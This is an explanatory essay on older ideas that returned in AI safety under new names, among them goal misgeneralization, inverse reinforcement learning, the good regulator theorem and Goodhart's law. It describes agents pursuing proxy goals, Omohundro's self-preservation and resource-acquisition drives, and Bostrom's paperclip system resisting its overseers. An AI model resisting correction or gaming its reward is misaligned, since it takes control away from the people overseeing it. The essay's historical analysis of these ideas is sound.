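# Rediscovered ideas in AI safety: how older concepts returned under new names

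## What counts as rediscovering an idea

AI safety research seeks to prevent or reduce the harms AI systems cause. Most of its vocabulary is recent. Terms such as "reward hacking", "outer alignment" and "activation steering" entered common use within the last fifteen years, but the problems and methods they describe are often older. Engineers, economists, neuroscientists and philosophers worked on several of them under other names decades before large neural networks existed. AI safety researchers borrowed some of this earlier work openly, renamed some of it, and arrived at some of the same ideas without having read it.

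The name for an idea can change even within one project. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained software agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team then placed it at random, the agents still ran the course competently to the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin. In an earlier public version of the paper, the team called this behaviour "objective robustness failure". By the time the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, they had switched to "goal misgeneralization", a term that the alignment researcher Rohin Shah had proposed, partly so that the field would not have two terms for one phenomenon.

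The idea was not new in 2021. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) already contains the warning that a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of related worries back to at least 2016, in online writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and list other labels from those discussions, including "optimization daemons" and "inner alignment". Machine learning researchers had also long studied systems that fail on data unlike their training data, under names such as "distributional shift" and "spurious correlation". Whether these are all one idea depends on what counts as the same idea, and on a few technical concepts.

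### Reward, alignment and activations

CoinRun is an exercise in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program acts, receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and adjusts itself to score higher. In CoinRun, reaching the coin earns 10 and everything else earns 0. Formally, the reward is a function R: S × A × S → ℝ, which assigns a number to the program's state, the action it chose and the state that followed. Chatbot developers use a similar method, in which the reward estimates how people would rate an answer. The mathematics does not ensure that the reward reflects what the designers intended. They have to find a function that captures their goal, and often they can write down only a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

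*Alignment* is the broader term. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Researchers commonly divide the problem in two. Outer alignment means specifying a training objective that captures what the designers want, and inner alignment means getting a system to pursue that objective. CoinRun is an example of the inner problem. The coin was a good thing to reward, but "go right" earned the same score in the training levels, and the agents learned that instead. Langosco and colleagues call the reward an agent appears to be maximizing its "behavioral objective", R′. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a capable agent earns little of R in a new setting because it is pursuing some other R′.

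A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a new one. *Activations* are the numbers the units compute for a particular input, so they differ from one sentence or image to the next. The weights, which set how strongly the units influence one another, stay fixed after training. A layer of 4,000 units produces 4,000 activations, which researchers treat as a vector, an arrow in a space of 4,000 dimensions. They can then measure the angle between the vectors for two inputs, subtract one vector from the other, or add a vector of their own while the network runs.

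### Who took ideas from whom

The older ideas come from cybernetics (the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control in machines and living things), control theory, economics, neuroscience, safety engineering and the philosophy of technology. These fields often had little contact with one another.

The *alignment community* grew up around a few institutes and websites. Burden et al. date its beginnings to 2000, when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Online communities formed in the same decade, and the vocabulary became more standardized. LessWrong and later the Alignment Forum became the main places for writing about alignment, most of which was never peer reviewed. After 2012 the success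 of deep learning, and then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), drew in money, new researchers and teams at technology companies.

*Mainstream machine learning* is the research published and judged at large general conferences, such as ICML and NeurIPS, and at their counterparts in vision and language processing. It overlaps with the alignment community. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), AI safety still had no independent conference, and its workshops took place at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, work in both communities. "AI safety" is also not the same thing as the alignment community. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad definition of the field, which includes bias and privacy as much as catastrophe, against the habit of reserving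 the term for catastrophic risks from future systems.

Researchers have carried ideas from older fields into AI safety, and in the other direction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps the terms that occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed safety papers. One cluster, on controlling agents safely under constraints in uncertain environments, closely matches the concerns of control theory and systems engineering. Such a map can show that two literatures share a topic, but not that the later researchers had read the earlier work.

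Ideas have also moved from alignment writing into mainstream machine learning, and these cases are easier to trace because the writing is recent. Two of the experiments that Langosco and colleagues presented at ICML began as proposals on the Alignment Forum. Evan Hubinger had suggested a maze test, and Matthew Barnett had suggested an environment with keys and chests, in which the agent earns reward only for opening chests. The team trained agents where keys were scarce and tested them where keys were plentiful. The agents went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for. The paper cites both posts and the 2016 discussions, an unusually complete record that lets readers trace the ideas from forum to conference.

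### Five relations between an old idea and a new one

A small body of research on how language models choose their output shows many of the ways an old idea can relate to a new one, and the examples are unusually clear because some of the work is mathematical. A language model can produce many different answers to the same prompt. *Minimum Bayes Risk decoding* (MBR), which speech and language researchers adopted in the 1990s, picks the answer with the lowest expected error. In practice, this is the answer that agrees best, on average, with the others. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) identified the same rule in several newer methods whose inventors had not mentioned it.

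*Independent rediscovery* means reaching an idea that is already in print without drawing on the earlier work, a pattern the sociologist Merton (1963) wrote about at length. The self-consistency technique looks like an example. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had a model reason through a question several times and kept the most common answer. This is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, though they did not present it that way.

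*Renaming* means giving a new name to an idea whose earlier form the authors knew or could easily have found. For example, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues coined "crowd sampling" for a method they described as minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The phrase "AI safety" may be another case. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) credits Roman Yampolskiy with coining it in 2010, when the usual names for the relevant concepts were "machine ethics" and "Friendly AI". However, this is Yampolskiy's own account, and he meant the phrase to mark a new direction of research.

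*Import* means taking an idea from another field and citing the source. Sebastian Borgeaud and Guy Emerson imported range voting, a system in which each voter scores every candidate, from the theory of elections and used it to choose among a model's outputs. Bertsch and colleagues show that the resulting procedure reduces to minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which Borgeaud and Emerson's own field already had.

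*Extension* means keeping the old idea and adding something that changes what people can do with it. An extension may also give the idea a new name. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would develop "drives" to preserve themselves and acquire resources, because both would help them achieve it. Bostrom elaborated the argument, and it now goes by his term, "instrumental convergence".

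*Mere resemblance* means that two ideas sound alike but turn out to be different. Engineers often combine several models by averaging their weights or the probabilities they assign to each next word. Both methods resemble minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding in that they pool information from several sources. But MBR compares finished answers, and Bertsch and colleagues conclude that neither kind of averaging can be explicitly formulated as a version of it.

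### Four tests

To decide which relation holds, one can put the same four questions to every pair of ideas:

1. Is it the same problem?
2. Is it the same formal object or method?
3. Could the later authors have known of the earlier work, and did they cite it?
4. What does the new version predict, or let people do, that the old one did not?

Whether two terms name the same problem is the hardest of these questions to settle, because the answer depends on how the terms are defined. *Mesa-optimization*, a term from 2019, describes a trained model that itself searches for ways to satisfy its own objective. Shah and colleagues treat it as a type of goal misgeneralization in their 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization*. Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal without running any internal search, and a model that does run one might pursue the right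 goal by undesirable means. They add that the difference could disappear under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization. These researchers read and thanked one another and adopted the same term, but still drew the boundary in different places. A claim that two terms name the same problem should therefore include the definitions it relies on.

Where there is mathematics, the question about method can have an exact answer. Given n sampled outputs y₁ … yₙ, MBR returns the candidate y′ that maximizes

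(1/n) Σᵢ G(yᵢ, y′)

where G, the gain, measures how well two outputs agree. Self-consistency returns the answer a that maximizes

Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Now let G be 1 when two outputs reach the same final answer and 0 when they do not. The formulas then differ only by the factor 1/n, which cannot change the winner. If a model answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, self-consistency counts three votes for 12, MBR gives 12 an average gain of 3/5, and both return 12. An identity of this kind settles the question of method and leaves the question of the problem open, since an election and the choice of a translation may share a formula without being the same problem. Most of the ideas in AI safety that have older counterparts exist largely in words, and for those the comparison has to go assumption by assumption.

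What later researchers could have known depends on what was published and on what they would have thought to search for. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding was already published under that name in the same field, so Wang and colleagues could have found it. But someone who thinks of self-consistency as a majority vote has no obvious reason to search for "Bayes risk". Self-consistency is therefore a borderline case between rediscovery and renaming, and comparing the formulas can't determine which it is.

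The line is even harder to draw across communities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 58% of the AI experts surveyed were unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check. Only 8% had heard of "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it were better informed. Participants who worried more about AI were slightly less familiar with concepts from empirical machine learning. This is one survey, and people may know an idea without knowing its label, but it is unsafe to assume that a well-read expert in one community knows another's terms.

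Asking what is new guards against dismissing an idea merely because an earlier version exists. The 2016 forum discussions of goal misgeneralization contained an argument, including an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success and produced creatures who care about food and love. Langosco and colleagues added a formal definition, experimental results and a partial remedy, none of which were in those discussions. Their definition used a method from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others to estimate whether a sequence of moves looks more like the pursuit of some goal or the output of an aimless device. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the wrong square was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for a policy that simply got stuck. The team also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly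 reduced the failure in CoinRun.

When an idea is rediscovered, some of what was already known about it can be lost. Wang and colleagues found through experiments that self-consistency worked best with sampling methods close to drawing answers straight from the model's own probabilities. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) theory explains that such samples give an unbiased estimate of those probabilities, and it suggests a purer form of sampling that they did not test. Others later extended self-consistency by filtering the candidates and loosening the definition of agreement, both of which MBR already included. Rediscovery can also add knowledge. In 2018, Hayato Kobayashi reached an MBR-like method through density estimation, a branch of statistics, without using the name MBR, and contributed bounds on the method's approximation error.

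### Limits of the evidence

Authors sometimes know an idea but don't cite its source, because space is short, because the idea is so familiar that nobody thinks to credit it, or because they picked it up in conversation and never learned where it came from. A citation is ambiguous too, since authors sometimes add one at a reviewer's request after they have finished the work. The best evidence is usually a direct statement, such as the note in which Langosco and colleagues explain their change of term.

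Terminology alone does not show whether one idea descends from another. Psychologists have names for two mistakes that come from relying on it. Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) defines the jingle fallacy as assuming that two different things are the same because they have the same name, and the jangle fallacy as assuming that two very similar things differ because their names do. Hanfstingl et al. (2024) trace the jangle fallacy to Kelley, who in 1927 gave "intelligence" and "achievement" as his example. The term "alignment" invites the jingle fallacy because subfields often share terminology but differ in motivation and scope, which is the starting observation of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025).

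Counting how often papers mention a method by name can understate how widely it is used. The share of papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, that mention minimum Bayes risk (MBR) by name has fallen from its peak, but researchers have kept using the method under another name. Bertsch and colleagues observe that "self-consistency", once the name of a special case of MBR, has become a catch-all for MBR-style methods on large language models. A search for "Bayes risk" would miss papers that use only the newer name.

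## Wiener's warning, inverse optimal control and the good regulator theorem

A search for "alignment" or "reward" would also miss some of the earliest work on the problems those words describe. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose book *Cybernetics* had named that field, warned that a fast machine with the wrong purpose could do damage before anyone understood what it was doing. Control theorists soon asked which purpose a given behaviour serves, and in 1970 two cyberneticians claimed to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Alignment researchers later worked on all three ideas, though how much they drew on the older versions varies.

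### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine that someone has not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program for IBM computers that reviewed past games, changed the weight it gave to features such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

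Wiener then argued that a fast machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism can therefore come too late to matter. He treated human supervision as a feedback loop, which needs information as much as it needs the power to act. He compared a badly informed supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because the brain does not receive signals from them about the body's position. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not know in time that it should be used.

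Wiener warned that the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might go bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also considered a learning machine that controlled a country's weapons. It would have to train on war games, since nobody could give it enough experience of real wars. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. When people cannot interrupt a machine effectively, he concluded, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

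Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he argued that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and returns only what people have put into it, apart from occasional malfunctions. He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

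This is a better answer to Wiener's claim about originality than to his warning. The bottle factory has no will, and it bankrupts its owner by following its instructions exactly. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" also leave room for the problem, since a programmer can specify a goal without foreseeing everything that follows from it. Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later attitude an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. He pointed out that Wiener had been much calmer in 1952, partly because Wiener then expected computers to remain far inferior to brains. In another draft of the comments, Samuel suspected that more recent computers would have made the obsession worse.

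Nick Bostrom later named a similar problem *perverse instantiation*, which means achieving an assigned task in an unexpected and harmful way. In his best-known example, which Burden et al. retell, a superintelligent system tasked with making as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips does not solve the problem. The system can never be completely certain that it has made a million, so it has a reason to keep counting and to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

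Wiener and Bostrom both describe a machine whose objective omits something people care about and which people fail to correct in time, but they explain the failure differently. Wiener attributed it to people being too slow and too poorly informed. Bostrom argued that a system built to make paperclips would also have an incentive to stop its overseers from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Slower machines and better instruments would help with Wiener's problem, but they would not remove the incentive Bostrom described.

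The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who uses the term *value alignment*, openly borrowed Wiener's argument. In 2016 he, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel opened *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with Wiener's sentence about purpose. Others already knew the problem when they came across Wiener. In the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a contributor was struck by how strongly the article overlapped with themes the forum had already discussed.

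Historians disagree on how much credit Wiener deserves. Burden et al. discuss Turing, von Neumann and the statistician I. J. Good in their section on early ideas, but not Wiener. The course notes *Historical Roots (1950–2015)* credit him with the first clear statement of the control problem. Later authors could also have reached the argument independently, because stories about wishes granted too literally are much older than computers. Wiener himself used the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie in the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". He also acknowledged that Samuel Butler had predicted in the nineteenth century that machines might come to control mankind.

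### Inferring a purpose from behaviour

If people cannot reliably write down what they want, a machine might infer it from what they do. Control theorists had already studied a version of this problem. A controller is a rule that turns measurements into actions, and an *optimal* controller minimizes some quantity, called the cost, such as a combination of error and fuel use. Engineers usually choose the cost and then calculate the controller. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), the engineer Rudolf Kalman started with a given controller and asked for every cost that would make it optimal. This problem is called *inverse optimal control*.

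Kalman worked with linear systems, a single control input and costs built from squares. The simplest case shows how the method works. Let x be how far a balanced pole has tipped. Left alone, the pole falls faster the further it tips, and a motor can push it with force u:

ẋ = x + u

The controller u = −kx pushes back in proportion to the tilt, and it keeps the pole upright whenever k is greater than 1. Suppose the cost is the integral of qx² + ru² over time, where q is the price of tilting and r, which must be positive, is the price of effort. Solving the equations shows that the controller is optimal only if

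q/r = k(k − 2)

For k = 3 the ratio is 3, so this controller is optimal for an engineer who wants to minimize 3x² + u². With k = 1.5 the pole also stays upright, but the ratio is −0.75, and no cost that penalizes tilting would make that controller optimal. Kalman's general result is that a stable controller is optimal for some cost of this form if and only if its "return difference", a standard measure of the effect of feedback, is at least 1 at every frequency.

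The example also shows why behaviour does not fully determine purpose. The equations give only the ratio of q to r. Minimizing 3x² + u² and minimizing 300x² + 100u² lead to the same controller, because multiplying a cost function by a positive constant does not change which action minimizes it.

Russell asked the same question about reinforcement learning in 1998, under the name *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). The task is to find the reward an agent is maximizing, given its behaviour and a description of its environment. Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for this in 2000. They were interested in animals and people as well as machines. Models of foraging bees, for example, assumed that the reward was a simple function of nectar, although a bee might also have to weigh distance, wind and predators.

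Suppose that an environment has a finite number of states, and number the actions so that the agent's choice in every state is action 1. Let R be a list of the rewards for each state, and let Pₐ be the table of probabilities that action a leads from one state to another. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Ng and Russell proved that the behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

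(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it carries on as it is. The inequality therefore means that taking a different action once, in any state, would not lead to a better future.

If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero for any behaviour, so every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore had to choose among many rewards that fit equally well. They preferred the reward that made the observed behaviour beat the next best alternative by the widest margin, with a penalty for large values. This is a reasonable rule for breaking ties, but it is the researchers' choice and isn't derived from the behaviour.

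The CoinRun agents showed the same ambiguity, because their moves in the training levels fitted both "reach the coin" and "go right". Watching an agent in other settings helps resolve it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that an observer can fully determine a reward only from optimal behaviour in several environments.

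People's goals are harder to infer than those of Ng and Russell's ideal agents, because people make mistakes. Someone who loses a game of chess probably did not want to lose. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how well they pursue it. The same choices fit a perfectly rational person with reward R and a perfectly perverse person with reward −R, who always does what serves them worst. Preferring simpler explanations does not reliably rule out the perverse person. Researchers who want a machine to learn human values from behaviour therefore have to make assumptions about human error.

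Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues changed the machine's goal from pursuing the inferred reward for itself to helping the person obtain it. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person, not to want coffee itself. They described a cooperative game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the robot a reason to learn the reward and the person a reason to behave in ways that teach it.

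Inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning are the same problem, studied with different mathematics. Kalman analysed linear systems through their response to different frequencies, and Ng and Russell used linear programming on states and probabilities. Robotics researchers later used both names. Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun used "inverse optimal control" in the title of a 2012 paper on learning rewards from demonstrations, and Chelsea Finn, Levine and Abbeel used it in a subtitle in 2016. Economists worked in a separate tradition. In 1987 John Rust estimated the costs that Harold Zurcher, who ran bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, must have been weighing when he decided which engines to replace.

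However Russell came to the question, IRL extends Kalman's version to nonlinear environments and to people whose cost functions nobody has written down. Kalman required a positive weight on control effort, so his test could show that no allowed cost function fits a controller, as it does for the one with k = 1.5. In IRL, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, so the basic definition can never rule out that an agent is maximizing some reward.

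### Whether a good regulator must be a model

To infer what someone wants from what they do, an observer needs to know what their actions lead to. Engineers who build controllers have a similar need, and many of them start by making a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby wrote that their theorem changed model-making from optional to compulsory, and that a brain that regulates well must learn by forming models of its environment. The theorem became famous, with more than 1,700 citations according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024).

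In their setup, the system has a state S, such as the positions of the aircraft around an airport. The regulator takes an action R, such as an instruction from the control tower, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby began with a set of "good" outcomes but then adopted a different measure of success, the *entropy* of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is low when the outcome is nearly always the same and zero when it never varies, whether or not anyone wants that outcome. If a heating system kept a house at exactly 45 °C all year, the temperature would have zero entropy.

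The good regulator theorem is that the simplest regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes always takes the same action when the system is in the same state, so its actions are given by a function h from states to actions. Suppose that in one state, which occurs 40% of the time, a regulator takes either of two actions with equal probability, and the actions lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. Over all states, z₁ happens 60% of the time and z₂ happens 40% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the regulator always chose the action that leads to z₁ in that state, the split would be 80 to 20 and the entropy 0.72 bits, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator may choose randomly only between actions with the same outcome. Conant and Ashby removed this randomness as unnecessary complexity because it achieves nothing.

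This result is much weaker than the title. A regulator that takes the same action in every state satisfies the theorem, because a constant is a function of the state. Richens and colleagues object that such a regulator gives no meaningful evidence of a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the state of the system perfectly, although in the paper's first diagram it receives only information about the disturbances. Conant and Ashby admitted that some optimal regulators are not models. They also remarked that there seemed to be as many definitions of "isomorphism", the kind of match they were looking for, as of "model", and that one could make almost any claim true by adjusting the definitions.

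Control theorists have a more demanding result, the *internal model principle* of Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham (1976). As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes it, under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must include a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. Cruise control is a familiar example. On a steady uphill slope, a controller that adds throttle only in proportion to the current error leaves the car slightly slow, because with no error it would add no throttle. Adding up past errors solves this, since the accumulated total can hold the throttle open after the error has gone. Because this total stays constant when there is no new error, it copies the behavior of a steady disturbance. To cancel an oscillating disturbance, the controller would need a part that oscillates at the same frequency.

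"Model" here has a precise but limited meaning, because the controller copies the source of the disturbance and not the road or the car. In its full strength, the principle applies only to linear systems whose behaviour does not change over time, and *The Algorithmic Regulator* notes that no equally complete version exists for nonlinear ones. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues write, in a paper on embodied agents, that control theorists took up Conant and Ashby's 1970 idea under the new name. *The Algorithmic Regulator* says only that the principle and the 1970 theorem play a similar conceptual role, without claiming that one came from the other.

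### Repairing the theorem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called Conant and Ashby's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He first changed the regulator's goal from low entropy to high expected utility, and let it see only data about the system instead of the system itself. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had used the data to calculate the probabilities of the system's possible states and then discarded the data. But it need not perform that calculation, so Wentworth looked for conditions that would force a regulator to store a model.

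In Wentworth's version, the regulator receives X, keeps a summary M, and later receives Y, which determines which "game" it has to play. The regulator is like a nurse who writes a note at the end of a night shift without knowing what the day staff will have to decide. The note must be short but contain everything that could affect their decisions. He proved that the summary must match the *posterior*, P(S | X), which is the probability of each state of the system given X.

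He needed four assumptions. The regulator must make optimal decisions, and the information must arrive in separate stages. The regulator must also have an incentive to store as little information as it can. The possible games must vary enough that any two different posteriors require different play in at least one game. If the day staff only had to decide whether to serve breakfast, a one-word note would be enough. Wentworth left open whether his smaller repair also worked for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* contains a proof for a regulator that has imperfect knowledge and tries to minimize entropy.

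Wentworth's forum post openly extended the original theorem, and academic work later cited it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) observe that two blog posts, one by the mathematician John Baez in 2016 and the other by Wentworth, had already shown that the 1970 proof does not establish what the paper's title claims.

Virgo and colleagues wanted to explain why researchers in artificial life keep building simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. They start with a set of acceptable conditions, such as a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. An agent counts as a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once in some set of acceptable joint states, never leave it. They prove that an observer can treat the internal states of any such agent as beliefs about its environment that change consistently as new inputs arrive. These beliefs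 may be trivial, so the theorem also covers the simple robots. They also depend on the observer's choice of interpretation, so a different observer could attribute different beliefs to the same agent.

### Capable agents and world models

Machine learning researchers now use the term *world model* for several kinds of internal model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators, video generators and models that predict the next observation and action, and notes that the idea has a long history in AI and control. The recent theorems about capable agents define the term more narrowly. They also responded to an ongoing disagreement about whether intelligent behaviour needs an internal model. Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that it does not, and that the world is its own best model.

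The first result came from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which studied agents that keep making good decisions when someone changes the environment, for example by moving an object or adding noise to a measurement. Richens and Everitt proved that, except in finely tuned cases, an observer who knows an agent's best policy under a large enough set of such changes can reconstruct the causes and effects that matter to the agent's decisions. The observer mixes two changes in varying proportions and finds the point at which the agent's choice flips. If the agent is not quite optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. The theorem covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, which excludes most of what a robot does.

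Richens and colleagues removed that restriction in 2025. Their world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume an agent that can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps, and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. An observer can then recover each probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

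√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an agent achieves goals of 101 steps at least half as often as the best possible agent. If a particular transition has a probability of 0.5, that probability can be estimated from the agent's choices to within 0.1.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose that a button turns on a lamp with some unknown probability. The observer asks the agent to press it 99 times and get either at most r successes or more than r, and watches which goal it pursues. A perfect agent pursues "more than r" when r is small and switches when "at most r" becomes more likely. If it switches at r = 30, the probability is about 0.3. The team tested a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was low and shrank as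 the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The exception is an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent, even an optimal one. Similarly, in Wentworth's result, a regulator needs a full posterior only when it may face many different games. In both results, the need for a model comes from the range of tasks rather than from regulation itself, which is why a thermostat can do its single job well without one.

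Planning derives behaviour from a world and a goal, and IRL derives the goal from a world and behaviour. Richens and colleagues complete the set by deriving the world from the goal and behaviour. They discuss both IRL and the good regulator theorem, citing Wentworth's criticism, so their theorem extends earlier work and acknowledges its sources. They argue that the theorem could help with safety, because people could extract a model of the world from a capable system they did not understand and use it to check the system's plans.

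As the team points out, an agent does not necessarily plan with the model that an observer can recover from its choices. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which is rarely true outside games and simulations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random, and proves that less general agents already carry enough information for an observer to build a model. But *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) judges the 1970 theorem to be of little immediate use for neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in the real world.

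## Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the optimizer's curse as reward hacking

People and institutions often change once someone measures them, unlike Kalman's balanced pole, which falls the same way whether or not an engineer measures its tilt. By the mid-1970s, writers on management, social policy and economics had all warned that a number tends to become less informative when decisions depend on it. AI researchers usually call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. They call it *reward hacking* when a program scores well on its reward or test without achieving what the designers wanted. They credit Goodhart, but the wording they quote comes from later writers, and much of their mathematics comes from a separate result about choosing between uncertain options.

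### Measures that become targets

V. F. Ridgway made the argument about management in 1956, in *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*. He looked at organizations that judged people by one number, by several, or by several combined into one score, and concluded that all three practices could harm the organization as a whole. Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) collects similar cases. Universities hope for good teaching but reward research. American soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war was won, but those in Vietnam went home after a fixed tour, so they had less reason to take the risks that winning required.

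The psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, stated the idea as a law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more heavily decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was police "clearance rates", the proportion of crimes solved. Officers under pressure could raise the rate by not recording complaints until they had solved them. They could also raise it in a way that corrupted the justice system itself, by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

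Campbell's evidence came from many places, though he admitted it was mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. Soviet nail factories judged by weight made the largest nails, and those judged by number made the smallest. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the election returns, although elections had far more safeguards against fraud. Campbell thought they were right because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while little had depended on the census until recently.

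Goodhart's law came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. They could measure money in different ways, for example with or without certain bank deposits, and each country tended to choose the measure that had tracked incomes most reliably. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), his own account reposted on a blog, Goodhart recalls that the shocks of 1973–74 made some decline unsurprising, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any pattern economists find in their data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited evidence.

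McIntyre (2000) quotes an encyclopaedia's explanation that this happens because financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. If a government restricts one kind of deposit, banks can offer customers something similar that the official measure leaves out. The regularity may have been genuine, but *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that it depended on the institutions that existed when economists collected the data.

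Robert Lucas gave economists a more rigorous version in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. He argued that a model fitted to data from one policy cannot reliably predict the effects of another, because people change their expectations when the policy changes. For example, a government may notice that unemployment was lower in years of high inflation and decide to raise inflation. Once workers and firms expect higher prices, they build them into wages and contracts, and the effect on unemployment fades. Goodhart considers his law a simpler statement of the critique's core idea, but also more general, because authorities also respond to targets. They want to announce that they met the target, so they may change their own behaviour or tolerate manipulation by the institutions they regulate.

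Ridgway came first by nearly twenty years, and Campbell cited him. The order of Campbell and Goodhart is less clear. Campbell's paper appeared in December 1976, after Goodhart's remark, but he had presented a version in Hungary in May 1974. Later authors often cite a journal reprint, Campbell (1979), which makes him seem to have come after Goodhart. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives Campbell priority and judges the two discoveries independent. Jeffery Rodamar has traced versions of Campbell's law back to 1969.

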